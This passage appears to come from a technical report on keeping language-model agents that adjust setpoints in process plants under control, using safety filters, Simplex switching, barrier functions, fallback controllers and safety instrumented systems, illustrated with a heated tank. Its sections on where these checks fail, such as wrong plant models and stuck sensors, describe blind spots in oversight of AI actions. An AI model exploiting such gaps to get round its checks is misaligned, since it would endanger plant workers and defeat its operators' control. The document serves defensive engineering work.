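The language models only generate candidates, and ordinary software controls which, if any, reach the plant. This division seems right because a persuasive explanation can't affect a rule that compares a temperature with a limit.

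In one test case, which closely resembles the tank, a simulated reactor's cooling valve sticks almost closed. The action agent has to find new setpoints for temperature, liquid level and feed flow that the remaining cooling can handle. The stronger model usually needed about two rounds of correction, while the weaker one often used all five of its rounds without succeeding, and the fallback took over. Telling a model which check it failed helps it fix a small mistake, but helps much less when it has misinterpreted the fault.

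An agent should have a time limit as well as a limit on attempts. Five attempts at three minutes each would take 15 minutes, but a tank at 84 °C reaches its alarm in 12. The models in the reactor tests were much faster, but an engineer should base the deadline on the process, not on the model's usual speed.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, use a simulation to check changes to a controller's tuning. Roll-to-roll machines pull a long sheet of film or paper over rollers, and the sheet wrinkles or tears if its tension is wrong. A language model looks at how the controller is performing and proposes new tuning values. What Li and colleagues call a safety filter then simulates the machine with these values and applies three tests:

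- The motor commands and their rates of change must stay within limits at all times.
- The controller must perform better than the current one on a score that combines average error, overshoot and settling time.
- The machine must stay close to its targets even if the simulation's parameters are somewhat wrong.

The last test is

$$\max_{\|\Delta\theta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \lVert y(t;\theta+\Delta\theta)-y_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert_\infty<\delta$$

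Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, such as friction and roller size, and Δ*θ* for an error in them no larger than *ε*. For every error within that range, the predicted tensions and speeds *y* must stay within *δ* of their targets *y*_ref. If a proposal fails any of the three tests, the filter rejects it, the language model revises it, and the cycle repeats.

The performance test has two weaknesses. First, the published score adds quantities in newtons, per cent and seconds without scaling them. Overshoot was around 16% in the simulations and average error around 0.4 newtons, so overshoot would determine the result of almost every comparison. Second, requiring an improvement can block a sensible precaution. In *From Detection to Action*, one successful response to a fouled cooling system was to cut the feed and accept lower production. A rule like this might have rejected that response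 as worse performance.

Li and colleagues tested the framework only in simulation and left hardware tests for future work, although the abstract mentions a lab-scale system. They did make the test harder by giving the filter an inaccurate model, in which friction was a third lower than on the simulated machine.

A digital twin can simulate a fault such as a blocked pipe or a worn pump only if somebody has described it beforehand. The plant also keeps changing after the simulation has run. For example, the feed pump may stop a minute after a move to 84 °C passes the simulation.

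### Safety filters that run all the time

Control engineers usually use "safety filter" to mean a faster check, which runs in every control cycle and uses the latest measurements. On the tank, it would sit between the temperature controller and the steam valve and check each valve command, whatever caused it.

A plant can be within its limits and already be certain to break them. A car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a wall has not hit it yet, but no driver can stop in time. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines safety through an invariant set, a group of states that the plant will never leave once it is inside. If the controller can still choose between actions, only one of them needs to keep the plant in the set. The main filter methods differ in how they find such a set and in what they do near its edge.

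#### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex arrangement is the simplest of these methods. It has a complex controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a decision module that chooses between them. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents it as a way to change control software safely while the system is running. A new version can control the plant, and the old, reliable version takes over if the new one misbehaves. An AI agent can take the place of the new version.

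The decision module has to switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still keep the plant safe. The states in which it can do this form the recoverable region. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set the switching point, which is to move the edge of the recoverable region inwards by the furthest the plant's state could move before the next check.

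For the tank, let the trusted controller simply close the steam valve. Heat already in the jacket may then warm the liquid by another 2 °C. To keep the tank from passing 90 °C, the trusted controller must take over by 88 °C. With the valve fully open and the feed flowing, the tank warms by 3 °C a minute, so a module that checks once a minute has to switch at

$$88 - 3 \times 1 = 85\ \text{°C}$$

The module has to check much more often than the agent makes decisions. If it checked only at each decision, every ten minutes, the switching point would be 88 − 30 = 58 °C, and the agent could never control the tank.

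The weakness of Simplex is that a cautious estimate of the recoverable region takes control away from the agent unnecessarily. With a switching point of 85 °C and a setpoint of 84 °C, a one-degree overshoot triggers the switch. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces this problem for mobile robots by preparing several trusted controllers and calculating the region during operation for the current conditions.

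#### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function lets the filter correct a command gradually instead of replacing the controller. Engineers choose a function *b* that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the tank, *b*(*T*) = 88 − *T* is the number of degrees left. The filter then requires, in every cycle *k*,

$$b(T_{k+1})-b(T_k)\ \ge\ -\gamma\, b(T_k),\qquad 0<\gamma\le 1$$

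The tank's temperature may therefore close at most a fraction *γ* of the remaining distance to the limit in each cycle. With *γ* = 0.2 and one-minute cycles, the tank may warm by at most 1.6 °C in the next minute if it is at 80 °C, by 0.4 °C at 86 °C, and not at all at the 88 °C limit. The temperature can approach the limit but can't cross it, provided that the prediction is right and some valve position always satisfies the condition.

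Among the commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the controller wanted:

$$u^{\star}=\arg\min_{u}\ (u-u_{\text{wanted}})^2\quad\text{subject to the condition above}$$

Suppose a valve opening *u* of 40% holds the temperature steady, and each further percentage point warms the tank by 0.05 °C a minute. The controller asks for 60%, which would warm it by 1 °C in the next minute. At 80 °C the filter passes the command unchanged. At 86 °C it allows only 0.4 °C, so

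$$0.05\,(u-40)\le 0.4\quad\Rightarrow\quad u\le 48$$

and the valve opens to 48%.

*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) develops the continuous-time version, in which the barrier's rate of change must satisfy *ḣ* ≥ −*α*(*h*). Many earlier versions required *ḣ* ≥ 0, so the tank could not warm at all, even at 76 °C. The paper also combines the barrier with a performance goal that the controller may give up when the two conflict. In its cruise-control example, the car holds the driver's chosen speed unless this would bring it too close to the car in front.

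The filter works regardless of where a command came from, which makes it attractive for use with language models. *Large Language Models in the Loop* treats it as the main way to override or adjust a model's commands before they reach the equipment.

Finding *b* is the hard part. For the tank it took one subtraction, but Schoellig and colleagues note that it is difficult in general for nonlinear systems, and that the result usually covers only part of the safe region. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead approximates the whole region by working through a grid of possible states. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables give 10,000 states and six give a trillion.

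Jäger and colleagues list chattering, meaning rapid back-and-forth corrections, as a drawback of safety filters in general, but Ames and colleagues derived conditions under which the corrections change continuously, to avoid this. An engineer would have to check that these conditions hold for the actual valve and cycle time.

#### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter avoids having to find a large safe set in advance. Before passing a command, it searches for a plan that would bring the plant to a known safe condition afterwards. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, developed a version for reinforcement learning. In each cycle the filter solves

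$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \lVert u_0-u_{\text{wanted}}\rVert^2$$

subject to

$$x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\qquad x_i\ \text{and}\ u_i\ \text{within limits},\qquad x_N\in S_f$$

The model *f* predicts each state *x* from the previous one over *N* steps. The last state must lie in *S*_f, a small region where a simple controller is known to keep the plant safe indefinitely. The filter sends only the first command, *u*₀, to the plant. If a safe plan can start with the requested command, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change to the command that allows a safe plan.

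Suppose the tank is at 86 °C and the controller signals the valve to open fully for one minute. The tank would reach 89 °C, and the heat left in the jacket could then raise it to 91 °C. The filter calculates that 80% is the largest opening that still allows a rescue. At 80%, the tank reaches 88 °C, then at most 90 °C after the steam valve closes. It then cools by 2 °C a minute and is back at 84 °C three minutes later. The barrier filter would allow only 48% with *γ* = 0.2. With *γ* = 1 it would also allow 80%, but the tank could then use up its whole remaining distance in one minute.

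If the filter can't find a new plan in some cycle, it continues with the plan from the cycle before. When that plan runs out, the plant is in the safe region and the simple controller takes over. A predictive filter needs more computation than a barrier filter because it solves a planning problem in every cycle instead of checking one step ahead. For nonlinear processes, these problems can be slow and hard to solve reliably. Schoellig and colleagues describe a variant that needs less computation, called model predictive shielding. It simulates one fixed rescue procedure instead of searching for the best plan, and if the agent's command would make that procedure fail, it applies the procedure instead of the command.

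#### Filters for tools instead of valves

These methods all need a mathematical model of the process, which doesn't exist for an agent that files work orders or starts procedures. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) builds a filter from logs instead. Engineers choose a few true-or-false facts about the situation. For the tank these might be "feed running", "steam on" and "tank full", which give eight possible combinations. The logs show how often each action has led from one combination to another. The filter blocks actions to keep the probability of an unsafe outcome during a task below a chosen limit.

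The same filter can work with any agent that respects it, and the experiments used one filter with a scripted agent and three language models. This would suit a plant that changes its model every few months. But the guarantee covers only the chosen facts. If nobody included "feed running", the filter can't distinguish a safe moment to turn on the steam from a dangerous one.

### When the model or the sensor is wrong

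All of these filters rely on predictions and measurements, and either may be wrong. Suppose the feed pump stops while the tank is at 84 °C. The temperature controller closes the steam valve, and the filter predicts that the tank will now cool by 2 °C a minute. Instead, it warms by 0.5 °C a minute. The filter goes on approving the closed valve every minute until the trip at 95 °C, because its model keeps predicting that the tank will cool. A temperature sensor stuck at 80 °C would be just as bad, since the filter would always calculate eight degrees of margin.

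Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) write in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. Bensalem and colleagues note that barrier functions lose their guarantees when the assumptions made about the environment no longer hold.

Engineers can design a safety filter to tolerate a certain amount of error, but tolerating more error leaves the agent less freedom. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) describes how to compute a backup controller that respects the limits under every disturbance up to a fixed size. If engineers allowed for 0.3 °C a minute of unexplained warming in the tank's barrier filter, the planned rise at 86 °C could be at most 0.1 °C a minute instead of 0.4, and the valve could open to only 42%.

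A second response is to keep small violations from growing. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed plant stays inside a set slightly larger than the intended one (a form of input-to-state stability). Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2021 filter adds a recovery step that can always find a solution, even when the plant is outside the limits, and steers the plant back towards the region where the normal filter works.

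These replies are convincing for modest errors, such as a slightly wrong heat-transfer coefficient. They do not cover the stopped pump, which shifts the temperature by 2.5 °C a minute relative to the prediction, eight times the allowance. However, software that compares each prediction with the next measurement would detect such a large error within a minute or two and could trigger a different response. The stuck sensor is harder to detect. Its steady 80 °C reading may give little sign of a fault, so the software needs a second sensor to reveal it.

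### Fallback controllers

A fallback controller takes over when the agent crashes, takes too long, loses its connection or repeatedly produces commands that the other barriers reject. For an agent that only changes setpoints, the fallback can be very simple, because the inner loop keeps running without the agent.

Engineers still have to decide which setpoint to use when the agent fails. Holding the last one avoids a sudden change, but if the agent had just raised it to 84 °C by mistake, the fallback would keep it there. Returning to 80 °C in steps of 1 °C is probably better for this tank. Another plant might need to finish its batch or shut down, and the right choice may depend on what was happening when the agent failed.

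A fallback works only if the trusted controller works and the plant is still in a state that the controller can handle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects the plant only from faults in the complex controller. If both controllers run on one computer and it freezes, neither is available. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts the trusted controller and the decision module on a separate chip. This also helps if an intruder controls the computer that runs the complex controller.

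Separate computers don't help if the equipment fails. If the feed pump stops, closing the steam valve no longer brings the tank back to a safe state, and the recoverable region that engineers calculated for a working pump is wrong. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor that estimates how far the plant's behaviour has departed from the model. The decision module can use this estimate to switch to the trusted controller even if the plant has not reached the usual boundary. The trusted controller is also designed to tolerate some physical faults.

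Researchers disagree about whether engineers must verify the trusted backup controller beforehand. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two approaches, one that puts most of the verification effort into the backup and the switching logic, and another that makes no assumptions about the backup. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues take the second approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). They check the backup's commands during operation and prove that the whole system is safe even though both controllers may sometimes issue unsafe commands. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16 aircraft from colliding. Checking commands during operation allows a more capable backup, but engineers must then trust the software that does the checking. For a slow process like the tank, where closing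 a valve is usually enough, a simple controller that engineers can verify beforehand seems the better choice.

### The safety instrumented system

The last barrier acts on the process, regardless of what the agent intended. Engineers design it under two international standards. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. Both require engineers to analyse what could go wrong and how likely it is, then make each safety function reliable enough to reduce the risk to a tolerable level.

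Independence matters because of how this calculation works. Suppose the tank would overheat once in ten years without a trip, and the trip fails to work one time in a hundred. Overheating then causes harm about once in a thousand years:

$$0.1\ \text{per year}\times 0.01 = 0.001\ \text{per year}$$

Multiplying the two numbers is valid only if the causes of overheating don't also disable the trip. Suppose the ordinary controller and the trip share one temperature sensor, and it sticks at 79 °C. The controller treats this as slightly too cold and keeps opening the steam valve. The tank overheats, but the trip also reads 79 °C and does nothing. The trip fails every time this happens, so the calculated figure of a thousand years doesn't apply.

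If an agent used one language model to propose the setpoint, check the simulation and decide whether to trip, a single misunderstanding could make all three wrong. Bensalem and colleagues warn of this risk in any design where several layers depend on one model. They suggest using different models or, for the physical layer, a process model that has nothing in common with the language model. They add that different language models may still make the same mistakes because they share much of their training data.

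A safety instrumented system is also limited to hazards that engineers have identified. The tank's trip shuts off the steam, which stops a jammed steam valve from overheating the tank but doesn't help with the stopped feed pump, because the steam is already off. Engineers would have to add another action for that hazard, such as opening an emergency cooling valve. They would also have to reassess the hazards whenever an agent gains new authority. An agent that can change the feed flow might cause a loss of cooling that previously required a broken pump, far more often than once in ten years.

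### Why open-ended agents fit the standards badly

Zhang points out that functional-safety standards assume engineers can analyse control logic exhaustively. The tank's trip has one input, one threshold and one output, so an engineer can check every case. A language model accepts any text and may answer the same question differently the next day. Zhang sees two ways forward and considers both open research problems. The standards could accept statistical evidence, as has begun to happen with autonomous vehicles, or designers could keep agents above a layer of predictable components that engineers can certify in the usual way.

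Statistical evidence would take a lot of testing. If a system passes *n* independent, realistic tests without a failure, a rough upper limit on its failure rate is 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that an agent fails less than once in a hundred emergencies would take about 300 tests without a failure, and less than once in a thousand would take about 3,000. A new version of the model could behave differently, and Bensalem and colleagues conclude that the probabilities would have to be re-estimated after each update. Simulators can run thousands of tests, but the result then also depends on how realistic the simulator is.

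Plant owners can use the second way now, and all the designs in this section follow it to some extent. The agent does not have to be predictable within the limits, and the safety case (the documented argument that the plant is safe enough) depends on the trip. This works as long as the agent doesn't make mistakes so often that they use up the margin the trip provides.

International standards bodies have begun to address AI directly. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes three uses: AI inside a safety function, AI controlling equipment that is protected by a conventional safety function (as with the tank), and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The document is a technical report, so it offers guidance but imposes no requirements, according to the certification company Nemko.

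A successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024, and the comment period on a committee draft of the examples closed in April 2026. ISO/IEC also plans for the series to cover how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system, which matters for an agent that reads documents and messages from outside the plant.

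## Keeping the process stable with an agent in the loop

The limits on the tank's agent still let it move the setpoint back and forth between 79 and 81 °C all day. These swings would make the product uneven and wear out the steam valve. In a plant where vessels feed one another, the swings can grow until equipment trips. An agent can cause them by acting on old measurements, correcting too strongly, or making a new change before the process has settled from the last one.

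### How permitted moves become an oscillation

After a change in the feed, the tank makes its best product at 79.5 °C, but the setpoint is still 80. Let *e* be the setpoint minus the best setpoint, here 0.5 °C. At each review the agent estimates *e* from the product quality and moves the setpoint to remove a fraction *k* of it. If the measurement is current and the tank settles between reviews, then

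$$e(t+1)=(1-k)\,e(t)$$

With *k* = 0.5, half the deviation remains after each review. With *k* = 1.2, the agent overshoots, but the deviation still shrinks quickly, from 0.5 to −0.1 and then to 0.02 °C. The deviation approaches zero whenever 1 − *k* is between −1 and 1, so *k* must be between 0 and 2.

Now let the quality measurement come from a laboratory that needs ten minutes. The agent then corrects the deviation from one review ago:

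$$e(t+1)=e(t)-k\,e(t-1)$$

Substituting *e*(*t*) = *z*ᵗ gives *z*² − *z* + *k* = 0. If *k* is above 1/4, the two solutions are complex numbers, so the deviation swings back and forth. These solutions are equal in size and their product is *k*, so each has size √*k*. The swings therefore shrink if *k* is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. With *k* = 1.2, they grow by about 9.5% per review, since √1.2 ≈ 1.095.

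| Review | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation with current data (°C) | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Deviation with data one review old (°C) | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.70 | −0.58 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

In the second case the agent corrects the same deviation twice. It lowers the setpoint by 0.6 °C, then does so again ten minutes later, before the laboratory has measured the effect of the first move. Every move in the table is within the agent's authority, because the setpoint stays between 78.8 and 80.5 °C and no move exceeds 0.84 °C. At review 7 the agent would request a move of 1.15 °C, which exceeds the step limit. Software that trimmed such moves to 1 °C would stop the swings from growing, but the setpoint would still swing between 78.5 and 80.5 °C once an hour.

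The longer the delay, the smaller *k* must be. With data *d* reviews old, the deviation dies out only if *k* is below 2 sin(π/(4*d* + 2)). *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) derived this limit for language-model agents whose false claims are corrected after a delay. To avoid swings altogether, *k* must be no more than *d*ᵈ/(*d* + 1)ᵈ⁺¹, a condition that *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (Berezansky and Braverman, 2009) cites from earlier work.

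| Age of the data, in reviews | Deviation dies out if *k* is below | No swings if *k* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

A simulation that checks one action at a time can miss this kind of problem. In Alhazmi's experiments on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, 3 of the 156 runs with a language model ended in a trip, all involving the liquid level in the product stripper. In one of these runs, the disturbance would have corrected itself, but the model took five actions between hours 4 and 10, such as cutting production and moving the pressure setpoint. Each action had passed a six-hour simulation, but together they set off a slow surge between the vessels, and the liquid level in the stripper fell too low at 16.5 hours. Alhazmi concludes that the checks should cover sequences of actions and reject quick reversals of a setpoint.

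### A slow supervisor above a fast loop

Haiping Du and Linping Chan give a general model of such arrangements in *Large Language Models in the Loop*. A language model occasionally chooses settings *θ* for a fast inner loop that engineers have already shown to be stable. Its choice at the *k*th call, at time *t*ₖ, is an ideal value plus an error:

$$\theta(t_k)=\theta^{*}(t_k)+\delta(t_k),\qquad P(\lVert\delta\rVert>\varepsilon)\le p(\varepsilon)$$

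The second expression limits how often the error *δ* may exceed any given size *ε*. If the best setpoint is 79.5 °C and the agent sends 80, *δ* is 0.5 °C. Du and Chan also assume that the error the inner loop passes on is at most proportional to *δ*. The tank's controller opens the valve by 5 percentage points per degree, so this error at first opens it 2.5 points too far.

The other imperfections of a language model resemble faults that engineers already know from controllers that communicate over a network:

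| Imperfection of the model | Counterpart in a networked controller | On the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Slow answers | Delay | The setpoint reflects readings from minutes ago |
| A failed call | A lost message (dropout) | The last setpoint stays in force |
| Numbers written as text tokens | Rounding to fixed steps (quantisation) | An agent that writes half degrees can miss by 0.25 °C |
| A plausible but wrong answer (hallucination) | Disturbance | The agent sends 82 °C when 79.5 is best |

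This comparison is useful because control theorists have decades of results on delayed, lost and rounded signals. Hallucination has its own row because it can produce a wrong setpoint that affects the tank, unlike a lost message, which changes nothing.

To include the disturbance, Du and Chan use input-to-state stability. A system with state *x* and disturbance *d* has this property if

$$\lVert x(t)\rVert\le\beta(\lVert x(0)\rVert,t)+\gamma\Big(\sup_{s\le t}\lVert d(s)\rVert\Big)$$

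The first term depends on the starting point and fades to zero with time. The second depends on the largest disturbance so far and is zero if there has been none. A bounded disturbance can therefore cause only a bounded deviation.

The tank gives a simple example. If every setpoint has an error of at most *D* and the data are current, then *e*(*t*+1) = (1 − *k*)*e*(*t*) + *δ*(*t*), and

$$|e(t)|\le|1-k|^{t}\,|e(0)|+\frac{D}{1-|1-k|}$$

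With *D* = 0.2 °C and *k* = 0.5, the deviation ends up within 0.4 °C of zero. With *k* = 1.8, the loop is still stable, but the same errors can build up to a deviation of 1 °C, so an agent that corrects almost too strongly amplifies its own mistakes.

Du and Chan combine these pieces to argue that, in general, the whole system should stay near its target if the inner loop is input-to-state stable with ideal settings and the model's error is bounded in probability. The remaining deviation grows with the size of the errors and the time between calls. They call this "a design template, not a theorem", because each design has to justify its own assumptions about the controller, the errors and the timing of the calls. They found almost no published system with a language model in the loop for which anyone had justified these assumptions.

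### Errors that break the template

Input-to-state stability limits the deviation in terms of the largest disturbance, but a bound in probability doesn't determine how large that disturbance will be. The tank's agent makes 144 decisions a day. If one in a thousand is wrong by more than 2 °C, such an error occurs about once a week. How often larger errors occur depends on the tail of the distribution. Under a bell curve, an error above 4 °C would occur about once in 400,000 years. Under a heavy-tailed distribution in which errors twice as large are only four times rarer, it would occur every four weeks, and an error above 8 °C every sixteen weeks. Du and Chan allow for heavy tails in their model, but the template's guarantee is then much weaker.

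Range limits solve most of this problem. If the agent's setpoint can't leave 78–82 °C and the best setpoint lies in the same range, the setpoint sent to the tank is never off by more than 4 °C, whatever the model writes. A few lines of ordinary software enforce the range, so nobody has to prove anything about the language model to guarantee this bound.

Errors that depend on the state of the plant are harder to deal with. Suppose that the agent is accurate near normal conditions, but its error can be as large as 0.6*e* when the tank is away from its best temperature. With *k* = 0.5, the worst case is

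$$|e(t+1)|=(0.5+0.6)\,|e(t)|=1.1\,|e(t)|$$

The deviation grows by 10% with each review until it reaches a limit. Here the error is part of the feedback, whereas the template treats it as external. Tests in calm conditions would hardly reveal this growth, because the agent makes almost no mistakes when *e* is small.

Errors like this have occurred on a laboratory rig. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, had language models set the power of two small heaters while a fan cooled one of them. In one case the model gave both heaters equal power and overheated the hotter one. In another it ignored heat losses, which increase with temperature. Compared with the calculated temperature, the prediction was 0.1 °C too high after 3 seconds and 3.3 °C too high after 30. Errors in the same direction don't average out. Current models are far better than those in this experiment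 and may not make these mistakes, but better average performance doesn't limit how large an error can be.

Getting a bound from the model is difficult because language models can give wrong answers with high confidence. Engineers could estimate one from past decisions, but decisions on a plant are not independent. A cold morning may affect twelve reviews in a row, so twelve good decisions on a warm day are weak evidence of how the agent will perform on a cold one. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating reliable bounds from such dependent records as an open problem.

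### Setting the pace

The usual first precaution is timescale separation, which means letting the agent act much more slowly than the process responds. Suppose the tank closes about 63% of the remaining gap to a new setpoint every three minutes. If the agent reviews the process every ten minutes, 96% of the change has taken effect by the next review. If it reviews every two minutes, only about half has, and the agent may make a second correction for the half that is still on its way.

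*Timescale Separation in Autonomous Optimization* (2019) calculates how much slower than the plant an automatic optimiser must be to guarantee stability. According to *Removing Time-Scale Separation in Feedback-Based Optimization via Estimators* (2025), this requirement can make the controller so slow that it performs badly. Bianchi and Dörfler (2024), in *A Stability Condition for Online Feedback Optimization without Timescale Separation*, prove that some optimisers do not have to be slower than the plant, whatever the plant's speed. However, their proof uses the optimiser's known mathematical form, and a language model has no such form that an engineer could use in the proof.

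Engineers also have to compare the time between the agent's decisions with the response time of the slowest part of the process that a change can disturb. Alhazmi's model made decisions at least 15 minutes apart. That is 25 cycles of the inner loop, but the combined effect of the model's moves took 10 to 22 hours to appear in the liquid in the vessels.

A minimum waiting time between changes can make an unstable agent stable without any change to the model. If the agent with *k* = 1.2 and data one review old acts only at every second review, each measurement it uses includes the full effect of its last move. The deviation then follows the first equation again, with 20 minutes per step, and goes from 0.5 to −0.1 to 0.02 °C.

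Waiting matters even more if the agent switches between controllers. Two sets of tested tuning values can each be stable and still produce growing swings if the agent alternates between them too fast. Each switch can briefly enlarge the deviation before the new controller reduces it. If a switch can enlarge it by a factor *κ*, and it then shrinks by a factor *ρ* per minute, the waiting time *τ* has to satisfy

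$$\kappa\rho^{\tau}<1\quad\Rightarrow\quad\tau>\frac{\ln\kappa}{\ln(1/\rho)}$$

*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) proves that this wait keeps the deviation bounded even under continuing disturbances. With *κ* = 3 and *ρ* = 0.8, the tank's agent must wait at least 4.9 minutes. Three minutes after a switch, the deviation could still be 54% larger than it was before the switch, but after ten minutes it is at most a third of that original size. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) derives a similar waiting time for linear systems whose behaviour is not fully known.

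Delay and switching use up the same margin. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, express this as a "stability budget". In a simplified form, the loop is stable if

$$\gamma>L\rho_a+\beta\bar\tau+\frac{\ln\nu}{\tau_a}$$

Here *γ* is the rate at which the deviation shrinks when the agent changes nothing. The three terms on the right represent the destabilizing effects of adjusting the controller's parameters at rate *ρ*ₐ, of a total delay *τ̄*, and of switching every *τ*ₐ seconds on average. *L*, *β* and *ν* measure how sensitive the loop is to each.

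In Eslami and Yu's simulated example, *γ* is 0.609, *β* is 2.5 and *ν* is 2.2. With no delay and no adjustment, the formula requires 1.3 seconds between switches, close to where the simulation became unstable. A delay of 0.1 seconds raises this to 2.2 seconds, and a delay of 0.2 seconds raises it to 7.2 seconds. Above about 0.24 seconds of delay, no waiting time satisfies the condition. A real loop might tolerate more delay, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary for stability. They admit that the constants may be hard to determine when a language model makes the decisions.

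One way to enforce the wait is hysteresis, a gap between the thresholds for switching one way and switching back. For example, the tank's agent could switch to a faster tuning when the feed falls below 14 °C and return to the normal one when it rises above 16 °C. If the feed temperature changes by at most 0.2 °C a minute, at least ten minutes pass between switches.

### Limiting corrections and holding the last value

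A step limit caps the damage from one wrong move, but the hourly swing on the tank shows that it doesn't guarantee stability. The fraction *k* also has to be small enough for the delay. When the data is one review old, *k* = 0.25 avoids swings, but removing four fifths of a deviation then takes about 50 minutes.

A language model that writes setpoints directly has no fixed *k*, so the same deviation may produce corrections of different sizes at different times. In *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt* (2026), a satellite-scheduling study, a language model chose numerical weights for another learning system. One weight jumped between 0.004 and 0.999, but when a small neural network chose the same weight, it stayed between 0.94 and 1.57.

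It may therefore be better to let the model interpret the situation and let a formula calculate the number. *Separating Diagnosis from Control* (2026) tried this in a simulation of a social programme against loneliness. A language model assessed the population, and fixed rules then changed each parameter by at most 0.05, with seven days between updates. This version did 11.7% better than one in which a language model set the parameters freely and its choices oscillated. The experiment changed the formulas and the caps together, so it can't show which helped, and a simulated social programme differs from a chemical plant. But the same division of labour would suit the tank. The agent could report that the product is overcooked and name the likely cause, and a fixed rule could then remove a quarter of the measured deviation.

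When a single call fails, the last setpoint can stay in force, and the tank misses only one correction. The next call should include the setpoint currently in force, because an agent that assumes its failed request went through will miscalculate the next move.

The last accepted value can also result from a slow drift. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, a disturbance pushed the column's product away from its specification, and in some runs the agent repeatedly adopted the drifted value as its new target. Each early proposal looked harmless in a 30-minute simulation. When the safety check finally blocked one, it held the last accepted target, which had already drifted, and it later rejected the agent's attempt to return to the specification. A one-line change to the agent's instructions reduced drifting runs from six in ten to none. On the tank,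 software could also compare the setpoint with its value a day earlier, since a slow drift shows up only over many decisions.

### Proofs for learned controllers and the case for faster agents

Engineers can prove more about small learned controllers than about language models. The standard tool for these proofs is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that works like stored energy. If it falls at every step from every possible state, the system must settle. For the tank with current data, *e*² is a Lyapunov function because each review multiplies it by (1 − *k*)², which is 0.04 when *k* = 1.2.

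Researchers have trained small reinforcement-learning controllers together with a Lyapunov function, and software can check that the function decreases throughout a region of states. The proof is only as reliable as the model of the plant, but it covers every state in the region, including untested ones. Du and Chan report that these methods have no working counterpart for language models. Software that performs exact checks doesn't scale to networks of that size, and a small change in the input text isn't guaranteed to cause only a small change in the output.

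They nevertheless think the restriction to a slow supervisory role reflects what can be proved today, and they see no fundamental barrier to using language models for lower-level control. One reason to try is that delay can itself cause instability, so a faster model could correct more strongly without starting an oscillation. On Vyas and Mercangöz's rig, an answer took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. The heaters kept running in the meantime, so the answer often no longer fitted the temperatures, and the checking software sent it back for another attempt, which added to the delay. A compact model on site avoids the unpredictable delays of a cloud service, which is part of the motivation for *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026).

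The results so far are mixed. On the rig, GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03 °C, against 0.76 °C for a PID controller. On the simulated distillation column, a language model worked with a conventional predictive controller and set new targets every five minutes. Adding the model cut the error to about a third when the column had to reach a new operating point, but made it ten times larger when the column only had to resist disturbances. Some of that increase may be due to the five-minute interval, but the experiment can't separate the effect of slow updates from that of poorly chosen targets.

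Du and Chan name three requirements for moving a language model into a fast loop: it must answer in time, a certified safety filter must check its commands, and someone must establish a bound on its errors. Smaller models are coming closer to meeting the first, and filters already exist. But a filter guarantees only that the plant stays inside a safe region. A filter that keeps the tank below 88 °C would still let an agent swing the temperature between 78 and 86 °C all day. Proving that the swings die out requires the error bound, which nobody has established.

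There is little reason to take this risk with the tank. The PI controller already holds the temperature, and a language model adds the ability to read logs and procedures, which don't change every few seconds. Where conventional controllers fail, as with the two valves at ENEOS Materials, a small trained network is fast enough and much easier to analyse than a language model.

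## Adding more agents without losing coordination

An agent that keeps the tank stable on its own can make it unstable when other agents correct the same deviation. Suppose the product comes out overcooked and three agents respond. One lowers the temperature setpoint, another raises the feed flow so that the liquid spends less time in the tank, and the third reduces the dose of catalyst, a substance that speeds up the reaction. All three use the same laboratory result, which is one review old, and none accounts for what the others are doing.

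Let *e* be the deviation in degrees, meaning how much cooler the tank would have to be for the product to come out right. If each of *n* agents removes a fraction *k* of it, then

$$e(t+1)=e(t)-nk\,e(t-1)$$

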